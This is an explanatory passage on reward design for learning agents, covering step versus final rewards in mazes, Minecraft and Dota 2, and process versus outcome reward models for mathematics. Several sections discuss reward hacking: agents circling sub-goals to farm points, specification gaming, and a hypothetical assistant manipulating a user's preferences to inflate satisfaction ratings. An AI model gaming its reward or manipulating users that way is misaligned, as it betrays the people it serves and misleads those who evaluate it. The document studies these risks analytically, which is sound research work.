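With B = 10, the agents settled on a 24-step route and collected 12 points in step rewards. With B = 1,000, nearly all of them settled on the 12-step route and collected an average of about 4.5 points.

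Discounting explains the difference. A final reward of 10 is worth 3.1 points at the start if it arrives on the twelfth step, and 0.9 if it arrives on the twenty-fourth. The longer route loses 2.2 points of final reward, but the extra keys and doors more than make up for that. With a final reward of B = 1,000, the same delay reduces its value by 225 points, far more than all the step rewards together.

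Of these game experiments, this is probably the closest to a test of the size rule as a deterrent. On the long route S was 12, more than the final reward of 10, and the agents gave up a quicker way to the goal to complete more steps. A designer would want this result if the quicker way were a cheat, but here it was legitimate, and the reward made the agents take twice as long.

The larger final reward didn't slow learning either. After 150 episodes, both groups reached the goal almost every time, even though a final reward 500 times the step reward goes against the advice to keep the two similar. The agents first learned a long route with the help of the step rewards and switched to the short one after much more training.

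### Equal rewards, rising rewards and penalties

In these mazes, every sub-goal gave the same reward. In *Designing Rewards for Fast Learning*, however, equal rewards slowed learning, while rewards that rose towards the goal helped. Sowerby, Zhou and Littman used a row of 60 states, with the goal at the right end. The agent started at the left end and could move left or right. Every third state was a sub-goal, for 19 in all.

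In the scheme without sub-goal rewards, each ordinary move earned a reward of −1 and reaching the goal earned +1. In the equal scheme, reaching a sub-goal earned −0.7 instead of −1, a small advantage of 0.3.

The slower learning with equal rewards is compatible with the maze results because goal-only agents were rewarded differently in the two tasks. In the mazes, they received nothing until they reached the goal, so they had to find it by wandering. On the row of states, they lost a point with each move. If all the learner's estimates start at zero, every action it has tried soon looks worse than the ones it hasn't, so it explores systematically. The sub-goal rewards were therefore being compared with a much better goal-only scheme.

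The agent could also earn the sub-goal rewards on the row repeatedly by stepping off a sub-goal and back on. Calculated with the task's γ of 0.95, the future return of an agent on the first sub-goal is about −17.03 if it walks straight to the goal and −17.08 if it steps off and on forever. Raising the sub-goal reward only slightly, from −0.7 to −0.65, changes these returns to −16.74 and −16.59, so the agent does better by never finishing. Learning may have been slow because the two returns at −0.7 are so close that a learner with rough estimates could easily confuse them.

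Sowerby and colleagues measured this difficulty with the "subjective discount", the lowest γ at which the intended behaviour is still the best by a set margin. A lower value means the agent doesn't have to look as far ahead. It was 0.951 for the equal rewards, 0.924 for the goal-only scheme and 0.823 for the rising rewards. Rising rewards partly offset the discount on later ones. They also give the agent less reason to turn back, since the next sub-goal always has a larger reward than the last.

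S was not literally larger than B here, because all the rewards at equal sub-goals were negative. Measured against an ordinary move, though, the 19 advantages of 0.3 add up to 5.7 points, compared with 2 for the goal. By that measure the steps did outweigh the result, but this didn't help.

The group also tried giving every state its own reward. The best version had a subjective discount of only 0.213, and all its rewards before the goal were negative, so that stopping along the way would never be more rewarding than finishing. The agent learned much more slowly with a second version, which also had a reward in every state but almost no difference in value between the best action and the next best.

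A computer program chose the rising rewards and the best state-by-state ones. It had to be given how every action changes the state and which behaviour the designers wanted in every state, and a designer with all that information hardly needs a learner.

### Tiered Reward

Zhou, Raman and colleagues, in *Tiered Reward*, replaced this calculation with a general rule. The designer sorts the states into tiers from worst to best, for example by how many sub-goals the agent has completed, and gives every state in a tier the same reward. The agent receives that reward for every time step it spends there. With k tiers, the rewards must satisfy:

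r₁ < r₂/(1 − γ) < r₃/(1 − γ)² < … < r_k/(1 − γ)ᵏ⁻¹ ≤ 0

The penalty for a single time step in one tier must be larger than the total discounted penalty for staying forever in the next tier closer to the goal. Receiving a reward r at every step forever gives a return of r/(1 − γ), so with γ = 0.95 the penalty has to grow by a factor of slightly more than 20 for each tier further from the goal. Six tiers, from farthest to closest, could have rewards of −16,842.1, −842.1, −42.1, −2.1, −0.1 and 0.

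No state gives a positive reward, so the agent gains nothing by circling. Completing a sub-goal only moves it to a state with a smaller penalty, and falling back brings large penalties.

For three tiers, where the agent can't leave the goal or an obstacle once it has entered it, Zhou and colleagues prove that the best policy under the rule is Pareto-optimal, meaning no other policy is better at either reaching the goal early or avoiding obstacles without being worse at the other. This guarantee doesn't determine how much extra danger a faster route is worth. For more tiers, they prove a similar result about reaching the better tiers early while avoiding the worst one.

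The designer has to sort the states but doesn't need to know how likely each action is to succeed. Putting the rewards in the right order isn't enough. In a small grid with a goal and a lava square, Zhou and colleagues drew 1,000 random sets of rewards in which the goal had the highest reward and the lava the lowest. In 90.5 percent of them, the resulting policy was worse than some other policy on the Pareto measure.

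They also tested learning speed on the four-flag grid that Ng and colleagues had used for potential-based shaping. Q-learning was faster with Tiered Reward than with a penalty of 1 point per step and a reward of 1 at the goal. It was also faster than with the step penalty plus shaping bonuses that used the tier values as potentials.

Those potential-based bonuses at first slowed learning by orders of magnitude. Suppose a state has a potential of −10 and γ is 0.9. An agent that stays in the same tier gets a bonus of 0.9 × (−10) + 10 = 1 point, so an untrained learner comes to prefer whatever it tried first. Starting all the estimates very high fixed this problem, but Tiered Reward still did better.

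The steep spacing becomes a problem with neural networks because their designers usually scale rewards to a narrow range. Zhou and colleagues scaled theirs to between −1 and 0. In a task with four rooms, performance fell as they increased the number of tiers beyond five. They attribute this to the rewards for the better tiers being too close to zero for the network to tell apart.

Like potential-based bonuses, Tiered Reward does not protect against shortcuts. An agent that skipped the flags by going through a hole in the wall would avoid the penalty for every tier in between.

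### Essential sub-goals that pay nothing

The opposite mistake is to give no reward for a necessary step. Molinghen and Lenaerts (2025), in *Zero-Incentive Dynamics*, studied this in a game where four agents have to cross laser beams to reach an exit. An agent can block a beam of its own colour so that the others can pass, but a beam of another colour kills it. Collecting a gem or reaching the exit earns 1 point, and a death loses 1 point and ends the attempt. Crossing a beam earns nothing, though the agents can't finish without it.

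Molinghen and Lenaerts trained five methods on this game. Two of them, MASER and HAVEN, are designed to find useful sub-goals on their own, but neither did better than VDN, an ordinary method for teams of agents that had already failed on the same map. The researchers suspect that both methods need some reward at a sub-goal before they can identify it as one.

All five methods learned to complete the game when each agent received a reward the first time it crossed each laser. The agents could also see which crossings had already been rewarded. These bonuses were potential-based, so they helped by making the right behaviour easier to find, and the step rewards didn't need to outweigh the reward for reaching the exit.

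A larger share of rewarded moves does not help by itself either. In a small grid, Molinghen and Lenaerts raised that share by removing up to four moves that earned no reward. An agent moving at random then reached the exit less often, because some of the removed moves had been useful.

Another experiment, on a smaller map with two lasers, delayed the reward for each crossing by up to four time steps while keeping the number of rewards the same. The shorter the delay, the better the policies the agents learned. In practice, similar delays can arise when a person has to confirm that a step is complete before the learner receives the reward.

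## Minecraft and Dota 2: long tasks paid by milestones

Agents in the mazes could finish in a few dozen moves. In Minecraft, a video game set in a randomly generated world of blocks, experienced players need about 20 minutes, or roughly 24,000 actions at 20 per second, to obtain a diamond. Diamonds lie deep underground, and a player needs an iron pickaxe to mine them. To make one, the player has to work up from wooden tools to stone and then to iron.

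An agent that acts at random has almost no chance of getting that far, so researchers reward milestones along the way. Several groups have used nearly the same milestones with very different rewards.

### Three reward tables for one diamond

The MineRL Diamond competitions ran from 2019 to 2021. *MineRL Diamond 2021 Competition* (Kanervisto, Milani and colleagues, 2022) lists twelve milestones, with rewards that rise steeply towards the diamond. Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023) kept the same milestones for their learning system, DreamerV3, in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, but gave 1 point for each. In both schemes, the agent can earn each reward only once per episode.

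Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022), in *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, instead rewarded each item up to a set quantity. For example, their agent earned 1/20 of a point for each plank, up to 20 planks. They divided the reward because they feared the agent might otherwise concentrate on planks and neglect the single crafting table. The reward table lists their rewards for the full quantity of each item.

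| Milestone | MineRL 2021 | DreamerV3 | VPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Planks | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Stick | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Crafting table | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Wooden pickaxe | 8 | 1 | 1 |
| Cobblestone | 16 | 1 | 1 |
| Furnace | 32 | 1 | 1 |
| Stone pickaxe | 32 | 1 | 1 |
| Coal | – | – | 2 |
| Torches | – | – | 2 |
| Iron ore | 64 | 1 | 4 |
| Iron ingot | 128 | 1 | 4 |
| Iron pickaxe | 256 | 1 | 4 |
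| **Total before the diamond (S)** | **547** | **11** | **24** |
| **First diamond (B)** | **1,024** | **1** | **2.67** |
| **S divided by B** | **0.53** | **11** | **9** |

The MineRL rewards break the size rule, but the other two schemes satisfy it by a wide margin. Baker and colleagues were aiming for a diamond pickaxe, which takes three diamonds and two sticks and earns 8 points. If the pickaxe is the final result, S is 32 and B is 8, which still satisfies the rule.

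Kanervisto and colleagues chose rising rewards to prevent specification gaming, and they cite OpenAI's account of the CoastRunners boat. They wanted an agent that came close to a diamond to outrank one that reliably collected easy items. Suppose one agent always gets as far as the iron pickaxe, while another obtains a diamond in half its episodes and nothing in the rest. Under the MineRL rewards, the first averages 547 points per episode and the second 785.5. With 1 point per milestone, the first averages 11 points and the second 6. Hafner and colleagues accepted equal rewards because such rewards make the return easy to interpret.

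DreamerV3's input at each step also included the largest number of each item it had held so far in the episode, which indicated the milestones it had already reached. It lost 0.01 points for each heart of health lost and gained 0.01 for each one recovered, so getting hurt and then healing earned it nothing. Baker and colleagues put no limit on rewards for diamonds and diamond pickaxes, but this repetition was harmless because they wanted the agent to keep producing both.

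The game's own records also make these milestones hard to fake. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025), the agent Dreamer 4 learned the diamond task from a fixed set of recordings, with yes-or-no rewards derived from the game events in them. According to the paper, training physical robots on live attempts is often impractical, partly because rewards are difficult to provide in real time.

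### How often the agents found a diamond

| Agent | Rewards in training | Training in the game | Controls | Episodes with a diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MineRL 2021, research track winner | MineRL's | 8 million steps | Disguised | None |
| MineRL 2021, intro track winner | The team's own | 2.5 billion frames | 20 hand-designed actions | 21 percent |
| DreamerV3 | 1 point per milestone | 100 million steps | Simplified | 0.4 percent |
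| VPT | VPT's | 16.8 billion frames | Mouse and keyboard | Almost 20 percent |

We can't tell from these figures which ratio of S to B works best, because the experiments differed in too many other ways. Episodes lasted up to 15 minutes in MineRL, 30 for DreamerV3 and 10 for VPT. DreamerV3 could craft an item with a single action, and Hafner and colleagues made blocks easier to break so that the agent didn't have to hold down a key for long. The VPT agent had to drag items around menus with a mouse and needed 60 consecutive attack actions to collect one log.

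No team obtained a diamond in the first competition, according to *Retrospective Analysis of the 2019 MineRL Competition on Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2020). In 2021, the research track banned changes to the rewards and limited training to the equivalent of about 450 full episodes. Its winner averaged 76.97 points, less than the 99 an agent earns by getting as far as a stone pickaxe. Many research agents got stuck before the wooden pickaxe. To make one, the agent has to put down a crafting table, face it and choose the right action. The reward follows immediately, but the agent needs only one wooden pickaxe per episode, so it gets little practice at making them.

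The teams in second and third place trained their agents to imitate human players, so we can learn little about the rewards from their results. The intro track's winning agent isn't a good test of MineRL's rewards either, because its team, WinOrGoHome, trained it with a more elaborate scheme of its own. WinOrGoHome scored 645.55 in the intro track and 22.97 in the research track.

The rewards an agent earns can be split very differently from the rewards on offer. The winning agent's 21 diamonds added an average of about 215 points per episode, about a third of its score. The rest came from earlier milestones, even though a diamond was worth almost twice as much as all of them together.

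Comparisons within each paper are more informative. Hafner and colleagues trained three other learning methods with the same rewards as DreamerV3. DreamerV3 averaged 9.1 points per episode, and the others averaged 7.1, 6.3 and 5.1. All ten DreamerV3 runs found at least one diamond during training, but the other methods found none.

Baker and colleagues kept the rewards the same and varied what the agent had learned beforehand. An agent that started from scratch received almost no reward and never learned to collect logs reliably. One that had first learned to imitate about 70,000 hours of online video reached iron ore and furnaces, with a return of about 13. An agent that had then also imitated videos about the early game reached a return of 25. It obtained an iron pickaxe in more than 80 percent of episodes and a diamond pickaxe in 2.5 percent. Human players with the same goal obtained them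 in 57 and 12 percent of episodes.

Even that agent needed a penalty for straying too far from its pretrained behaviour. Without the penalty, it learned to obtain only logs, planks, sticks and crafting tables, probably because it forgot later skills before it could earn rewards for them. With S and B fixed, results ranged from almost no reward to diamond tools.

DreamerV3 and VPT show that an agent can finish a task even when its step rewards add up to a large total. Once DreamerV3 had an iron pickaxe, the only milestone reward left to earn was the one for the diamond.

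But as in Pac-Man, the game requires nearly all the steps, so there were few shortcuts for a large S to deter. Baker and colleagues mention only small ones. The agent that started from scratch sometimes got sticks by breaking leaves, which skips the logs and planks but doesn't bring the agent any closer to a diamond.

### When the final reward is too far away

The size rule compares total rewards, but agents in long tasks usually discount later rewards. DreamerV3 used a discount factor of γ = 0.997 per step, so a reward 1,200 steps (one minute) away counts for only 2.7 percent of its value. At the start of an episode, a diamond 24,000 steps away is worth practically nothing, whether its reward is 1 point or 1,024, and the next milestone matters far more.

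Discounting this steep can make the size rule fail. Suppose the diamond and each of the eleven earlier milestones are worth 1 point, and the earlier milestones come one minute apart. At the start, those eleven milestones have a total discounted value of about 0.028 points, almost all of it from the first. A shortcut that reached the diamond in 30 seconds and ended the episode would be worth 0.165 points, about six times as much, even though S is eleven times B before discounting.

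A designer who relies on S > B therefore has to check the discounted totals, especially when the steps are far apart.

DreamerV3's small health reward could matter for the same reason. The agent loses 0.01 points when it loses a heart, which equals the discounted value of a diamond it is certain to get 77 seconds later. It may recover the heart, which reduces the loss. Hafner and colleagues didn't investigate whether the health reward helped.

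An agent that focuses on the next reward can also make the one after it harder to reach. Baker and colleagues give an example from their own scheme. Once the agent has made a wooden pickaxe, the quickest way to earn the cobblestone reward is to dig straight down and leave the crafting table behind. But the agent needs a crafting table to make the next tool, the stone pickaxe, so it would do better to spend a few seconds picking up the table first.

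The agent had little use for some of the rewarded items. Baker and colleagues included torches because they improve visibility and stop enemies from appearing, but they rewarded the agent only for obtaining them, and it rarely placed any. They rewarded coal partly because it can fuel iron smelting, but the agent rarely used it for that. Coal and torches together account for 4 of the 24 points in S, so the designers' idea of an honest attempt included work that this agent could largely do without.

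### Dota 2: rewards for gold, buildings and winning

Dota 2 is a video game for two teams of five players, each controlling one hero. Heroes collect gold and experience, which make them stronger, and destroy the buildings that protect the other team's base. A team wins by destroying the opposing base's main building, the ancient. A game lasts about 45 minutes.

OpenAI trained a system called OpenAI Five mainly by having it play against itself. Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019), in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, list its rewards, including these:

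| Event | Points | Who receives them |
|---|---|---|
| Winning the game | 5 | Every hero on the team |
| Gaining one unit of gold | 0.006 | The hero who gains it |
| Gaining one point of experience | 0.002 | The hero who gains it |
| Destroying a tower | 2.25 to 4.5, depending on its position | Every hero on the team |
| Destroying a barracks | 6 | Every hero on the team |
| Dying | −1 | The hero who dies |
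| Killing an enemy hero | −0.6 | The hero who makes the kill |

Berner and colleagues subtracted 0.6 points for killing an enemy because a kill also brings a lot of gold and experience, and they didn't want the combined reward to be too large.

The paper doesn't report a step total for a typical game, but the table allows a rough estimate. Destroying one barracks is worth more than winning, and so is gaining 834 units of gold. A hero who gains, say, 400 gold a minute for 45 minutes would earn 108 points from gold alone. Before any adjustments, S is therefore many times B.

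Two adjustments change this. The first subtracts the opposing heroes' average reward from each hero's reward. The second multiplies every reward except the one for winning by 0.6 for every ten minutes of play, which reduces the 108 points to about 42. If the opposing heroes gain 350 gold a minute, subtracting their rewards leaves a little over 5 points, about the same as the reward for winning.

Because of the subtraction, a team gains nothing from collecting gold if its opponents collect it equally fast. Berner and colleagues added the time scaling because heroes are much more powerful late in the game and earn rewards faster. Without it, training would concentrate on the late game and neglect the opening.

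The scaling also reduces the incentive to delay winning. Suppose a team could win for certain after 30 minutes, but its heroes are each gaining 200 more gold a minute than their opponents. OpenAI Five's final discount setting had a horizon of 14 minutes, so a reward 14 minutes away counted for about 37 percent of its value. Waiting one more minute would reduce each hero's discounted reward for winning by about 0.34 points. Without time scaling, the extra gold would add about 1.2 points, so the team would gain by waiting. With the scaling, it adds only 0.24, so the team does better to finish. At 20 minutes, though, the same lead would still make waiting worthwhile, so the scaling doesn't remove the incentive entirely.

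The discount horizon also affects how much winning counts. Berner and colleagues lengthened it from 1 minute to 14 during training. A win ten minutes away is worth 0.18 points with a 3-minute horizon and about 2.4 with a 14-minute one. When they resumed training an already skilled agent with different horizons, longer horizons led to more wins, with diminishing returns between 6 and 12 minutes.

Another setting, called team spirit, determined how much the heroes shared their rewards. At 0, each hero kept its own reward, and at 1, all five received the team's average. Berner and colleagues started at 0.3 because individual rewards made it clearer which hero's actions had helped. They later raised the setting to 1 so that the heroes would play for the team.

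The whole scheme loosely follows potential-based shaping, but Berner and colleagues note that that method's guarantees don't apply to it. The reward for gold clearly departs from the method, since a hero keeps the points for gaining gold even after spending or losing it.

In April 2019, OpenAI Five beat the reigning world champions, OG, by two games to none. It then won 99.4 percent of 7,257 games against the public, although human players had abandoned 3,140 of the games counted as wins. Large rewards along the way didn't keep it from learning to win, but Berner and colleagues think the rewards probably influenced its style of play.

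### Winning as the only reward

Berner and colleagues also ran a small experiment that rewarded the agent only for winning or losing. To their surprise, it learned to beat a hand-written program consistently. The agent reached 155 on their skill scale, compared with about 100 for the hand-written program and 254 for the version of OpenAI Five that beat OG. Random play scores 0 on this scale, and a side rated about 8.3 points above its opponent wins roughly 80 percent of games.

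The agent rewarded only for the result needed much more practice than one trained with the full set of rewards. It played less effectively early in the game but learned to coordinate fights towards the end. Its discount horizon was one hour, compared with three minutes for the agent trained with the full rewards. With a three-minute horizon, a win 45 minutes away would be worth less than a millionth of its full value at the start of the game.

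The comparison suggests that step rewards mainly sped up learning, as in Pac-Man. The run rewarded only for the result was too small to show whether it could eventually have matched OpenAI Five.

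## Mathematics problems: marking each step against marking the answer

Minecraft's game records can confirm a milestone, but a person or another model has to judge each step in a written mathematics solution. Early research on step feedback for language models therefore dealt mostly with how to build a grader and whether marking every step gives better results than checking only the answer.

### Two kinds of grader

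Solutions are usually divided into steps at line breaks. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a version of GPT-4 on its own correct solutions, laid out one step per line, to teach it the layout rather than new mathematics.

An outcome reward model (ORM) is a second language model that scores a whole solution. To train one, researchers sample many solutions from the solver, compare each final answer with the known one, and label the solution 1 or 0. The ORM then learns to predict the label. As *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) defines it, the ORM's output is the probability that the final answer is correct. For a label y and a predicted probability r, the quantity that training reduces is:

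loss = −[y log r + (1 − y) log(1 − r)]

For a correct solution, the loss is about 0.11 if the ORM gives it 0.9 and 2.3 if the ORM gives it 0.1.

A process reward model (PRM) uses the same loss, but each step has its own label and prediction. A PRM is harder to build only because the labels are harder to get.

To rank whole solutions, researchers combine a PRM's step scores into one number. Lightman and colleagues multiply them, which gives the estimated probability that every step is correct. Other researchers take the lowest score. Multiplying ranks a solution with three steps at 0.90 each (0.73) above one with ten steps at 0.95 each (0.60), while taking the lowest score reverses the order. Under either method, an extra step can never raise a solution's score, whereas the step total S grows with every rewarded step.

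### Labels from people

Lightman and colleagues employed people to mark steps as positive, neutral or negative. A positive step is correct, reasonable and brings the solution closer, a neutral step is correct and reasonable but doesn't bring it closer, and any other step is negative. The labellers saw the correct final answer but no reference solution, because the researchers didn't want to limit them to one way of solving the problem. Before starting, each labeller had to agree with the researchers' marks at least 75 percent of the time on 30 test questions.

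The resulting dataset, PRM800K, has about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. Most of these solutions are wrong because the researchers picked wrong solutions that their current PRM rated highly, since each had to contain at least one mistake the PRM had missed. In a smaller simulation, this kind of selection made labelling about 2.6 times as efficient. Labellers stopped at the first negative step, so for a wrong solution the dataset records where the reasoning first failed.

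In an early phase that produced about 5 percent of the labels, labellers judged several possible next steps, and the solution continued from a positive one, or from a neutral one if none was positive. Solutions often got stuck in endless runs of neutral steps, which were reasonable but made very slow progress. This is a difficulty for any scheme that rewards acceptable steps, because if each one earned points, a solver could keep collecting them without getting closer to an answer. Lightman and colleagues nevertheless got their best results by counting neutral steps as positive, which is safe when the step scores are multiplied but would be risky if they were added.

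### Labels from continuations

Human labels are expensive, especially for advanced mathematics. *Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) replaced the labellers with a language model called a completer. The completer takes a solution up to a given step and writes N different endings, and a program counts how many reach the known answer. The step's "soft" label is the fraction that do, and its "hard" label is 1 if at least one does and 0 otherwise.

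Suppose a shop has 3 boxes of 8 pencils and sells 5, so 19 remain. The table shows three possible first steps with invented results for N = 4.

| First step | Answers from four endings | Soft label | Hard label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 8 = 24 | 19, 19, 29, 19 | 0.75 | 1 |
| 3 + 8 = 11 | 6, 6, 19, 6 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 5 × 8 = 40 | 35, 37, 35, 35 | 0 | 0 |

In the second row, one ending corrected the mistake by starting again, which was enough to give a wrong step full marks. This becomes more likely with more endings. If the completer recovers from a wrong step one time in ten, the hard label from N endings is wrong with probability 1 − 0.9ᴺ, which is 34 percent for N = 4 and 57 percent for N = 8.

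Wang and colleagues saw signs of this when they labelled 160 steps by hand. With a 70-billion-parameter completer, the hard labels were right 86 percent of the time at N = 4 and less often at higher N, while the soft labels kept getting closer to the human ones as N rose. The group still trained its PRM on hard labels, which were easier to fit into ordinary language-model training, and found that the choice made little difference to the grader's quality. It produced those labels with a 7-billion-parameter completer and N = 8, so the 86 percent figure doesn't measure the accuracy of the PRM's training labels.

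A human labeller judges whether a step is right, while the completer measures whether it helps to reach the answer. A line that states "19 pencils remain" with no working would probably get a perfect label from the completer, because nearly every ending would repeat it. The completer's labels therefore offer little protection against unexplained jumps to the answer. A sound step can also get a zero if the problem is too hard for the completer.

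Later work has mostly refined the method. Tree search organises the continuations more efficiently, and *MM-PRM* (2025) describes it as the most effective recent approach. According to *LeanPRM* (2026), most step labels still come from people or sampled continuations, but its own come from Lean, a system that lets a computer check a proof line by line.

### Grade-school problems: answers and reasoning

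Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, compared the two kinds of feedback on GSM8K, using a 70-billion-parameter model at DeepMind. They measured two error rates. The final-answer error is the share of the 1,319 test problems that a system gets wrong. The trace error is the share of correctly answered problems whose written reasoning contains at least one mistake. People estimated it by checking 200 of these problems for each system.

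The most outcome-based training started from a prompt with five worked examples. The model wrote 96 solutions to each problem, kept those with the correct answer, and trained on them, for up to five rounds. The most process-based training had the model imitate the written solutions that come with GSM8K. Two other methods used a reward model to choose training solutions. One kept the complete solution with the highest ORM score. The other built a solution step by step, each time keeping the one with the highest PRM score from 96 versions of the next step that the model proposed.

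For this PRM, annotators marked the first major mistake in 1,560 solutions, which gave 9,856 step labels. At test time, every system again generated 96 solutions to each problem and selected one, either by majority vote on the answer or using a reward model.

| Training | Chosen by | Final-answer error (percent) | Trace error (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer check | Majority vote | 23.5 | 19.8 |
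| Imitation | Majority vote | 22.3 | 11.4 |
| Answer check | ORM | 16.6 | 12.4 |
| Imitation | ORM | 14.8 | 4.4 |
| Imitation | PRM | 14.1 | 3.5 |
| ORM scores | ORM | 13.8 | 5.5 |
| Imitation, then ORM scores | ORM | 12.7 | 3.4 |
| Imitation, then PRM scores | PRM | 12.9 | 3.8 |

The first two rows differ by only 1.2 points on answers, even though the answer check needs one to four tokens of human-provided text per question and imitation needs hundreds. They differ far more on reasoning. Multiplying the figures gives about 15 correct answers with faulty reasoning per 100 problems in the first row, compared with about 9 in the second.

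In one example, the answer-trained model had to work out how many face masks a man uses every two days if he changes his mask twice on each of three daily outings. It correctly calculated 6 masks a day. It then wrote that "there are 2 days in a day" and multiplied by 2, but its answer of 12 was correct, so the solution gets full marks when only the answer is checked.

Uesato and colleagues conclude that sound reasoning needs either step feedback or a reward model that imitates it. Surprisingly, their ORM imitated step feedback even though it had learned only from final answers. Its predictions matched the human step labels 85 percent of the time and the answer labels only 77 percent. The researchers suspect that recognising a sound step is easier for the model than working out the answer. Training on ORM scores instead of the answer check cut the trace error from 12.4 to 5.5 percent. This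 training used no human step labels, and the only written solutions it used from the dataset were the five examples in the prompt.

The abstract reports that the final-answer error fell from 16.8 to 12.7 percent and the trace error from 14.0 to 3.4. Both new figures come from one system, trained by imitation and then on ORM scores, but the old ones come from two different systems. The 16.8 is from a 175-billion-parameter model with an ORM, and the 14.0 is from a 540-billion-parameter model that worked from examples in its prompt and got 25.6 percent of answers wrong. The drops therefore show progress over earlier records but don't measure the effect of step feedback. The trace errors are also uncertain because raters often disagreed. The 3.4 percent becomes 0 if both raters have to find a mistake and 6.8 if one is enough.

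None of this tests the size rule. When Uesato and colleagues trained on PRM scores, they treated each step as a separate attempt and compared candidates only with other versions of the same step. They never added the scores together, so the solver gained nothing by writing more steps. Solutions were also limited to 15 steps.

### Choosing among finished solutions

Lightman and colleagues, at OpenAI, used harder problems, from the MATH collection of competition mathematics, and far more human labels. Their main test was best-of-N selection. The solver wrote up to 1,860 solutions to each of 500 held-out problems, a grader picked one, and a program checked its final answer. The answer was correct on 78.2 percent of problems when the PRM picked, 72.4 percent when the ORM picked, and 69.6 percent with majority voting. The PRM's lead grew as the number of solutions increased.

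The ORM's training set was about ten times as large as the PRM's and consisted of ordinary samples, while the PRM's set, PRM800K, was full of convincing wrong solutions. To make the comparison fairer, the researchers trained smaller graders on identical solutions, using their large PRM in place of human labellers. Step labels still produced clearly better graders than outcome labels did, whether the outcome labels came from the usual answer check or from the large PRM's assessment of the whole solution. The PRM's outcome labels worked better than the answer check because they could mark a solution wrong for faulty reasoning even when its answer was correct.

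The large PRM also did well on 234 questions from recent examinations in physics, chemistry, calculus and competition mathematics. Choosing from 100 solutions to each question, it was right 72.9 percent of the time, compared with 63.8 percent for the ORM and 61.3 percent for majority voting.

Lightman and colleagues think these results are compatible with the GSM8K study, in which the two methods did almost equally well on final answers. In their smaller experiments, a little step feedback did about as well as a lot of outcome feedback, and step feedback did better only as the number of labels grew.

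The solver itself never learned from the PRM. The paper states that the researchers did not try to improve the solver with reinforcement learning, and that "supervision" refers to the training of the grader. OpenAI's public announcement, *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023), can mislead on this point because it describes a model trained "by rewarding each correct step of reasoning". The 78.2 percent is therefore evidence that a PRM can recognise good solutions written by a model that had no opportunity to adapt to it, but not evidence about step rewards as a training signal.

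Selection does expose some of a grader's errors, since a larger pool is more likely to contain a wrong solution that the grader scores highly. Wang and colleagues saw this with 7-billion-parameter reward models, which chose worse solutions as the number of candidates rose, while 70-billion-parameter models chose better ones. Training exposes more of these errors, because each wrong solution that scores highly makes similar ones more likely.

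### The safety argument

Lightman and colleagues argue that step feedback is safer as well as more accurate, because it directly rewards reasoning that people endorse. Outcome feedback uses results as a stand-in for good behaviour, and a model may learn to exploit the difference. Step feedback should also make the reasoning easier for people to follow. Safer methods sometimes reduce performance, a loss known as an alignment tax. In this study, the model trained with step feedback picked more correct answers, so the researchers call the effect a "negative alignment tax", which could encourage developers to adopt the method.

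The experiment supports the claim about performance, but only when the PRM is used to select solutions. It didn't test the claim about what a model learns when its steps earn the reward, because no solver in the study was trained that way. The main test also counted only final answers, so it doesn't show how many of the solutions the PRM chose were correct at every step.

Uesato and colleagues also argue that step rewards can discourage tampering, in which a system interferes with the source of its own rewards. Their example is an assistant trained to maximise a user's total satisfaction, which might nudge the user towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. If the user instead rates each action, and the rating counts only for that action, the assistant gains nothing from changing how the user will rate later ones. This protection is lost if training credits an early step with the points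 that later steps earn, as a step total does, because the assistant then has a reason to influence the later ratings.

Lightman and colleagues warn that it is unknown how far their results extend beyond mathematics. Uesato and colleagues expect the gap between feedback on steps and feedback on answers to be wider in other fields. A faulty step in a mathematics problem usually spoils the answer, so rewarding answers also favours sound steps to some degree. By contrast, manipulating a user may well improve the result the user reports.

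Researchers have been slow to test this. *PRO-Step* (September 2026) described work on PRMs as still concentrated on formal reasoning, where logic determines whether a step is correct. It studies question answering with retrieved documents, where a grader must also check that the documents support each step. How widely PRMs work is uncertain even within mathematics. *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) cites a 2024 finding by Zheng and colleagues that existing PRMs typically fail on problems harder than those in GSM8K and MATH.

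### Training the solver on step scores

Wang and colleagues then trained solvers with their PRM. They used Proximal Policy Optimization, the method from which GRPO derives, and gave a reward at the end of every step. For comparison, they trained the same solvers with a single reward from an ORM at the end of the solution. They describe no separate reward for the answer in the stepwise version, so B is zero, or at most part of the last step's score, and S > B holds by default.

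Step rewards led to higher accuracy than the ORM on both datasets. On MATH, the 7-billion-parameter model Mistral-7B scored 28.6 percent before either was used, 31.3 percent with the ORM and 33.0 percent with step rewards. LLaMA2-7B scored 19.2, 20.8 and 21.6 percent, respectively.

The next table compares these results on GSM8K with those from two other studies, all for a solver that writes a single solution. The Uesato row covers the systems that began with imitation.

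| Study | Solver's size (parameters) | Source of step scores | Accuracy with step rewards (percent) | Accuracy with whole-solution rewards (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uesato and colleagues | 70 billion | PRM, human labels | 65.6 | 68.8 (ORM) |
| Wang and colleagues, LLaMA2 | 7 billion | PRM, continuations | 73.2 | 70.8 (ORM) |
| Wang and colleagues, Mistral | 7 billion | PRM, continuations | 84.1 | 81.8 (ORM) |
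| Palandye and colleagues | 0.5 billion | Reference solutions | 63.7 | 53.8 (answer check) |

The studies differed in base model, training method and step grader as well as model size, so the larger gains from step rewards in small models may have nothing to do with size. In the Uesato row, for instance, the PRM was trained on only 1,560 labelled solutions, while the ORM was trained on 96 samples per problem.

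Wang and colleagues also found that their PRM was less useful after it had trained the solver. They tested it on 500 MATH problems with 256 candidate solutions each. Before training, the PRM's choices were correct 37.3 percent of the time, against 35.1 percent for majority voting. After training, the figures were 41.1 and 42.3 percent. They think the original PRM was no longer good enough for the improved solver. For the condition on g and f, rates measured before training may therefore be too optimistic. The study didn't check whether the trained solvers' reasoning was sound.

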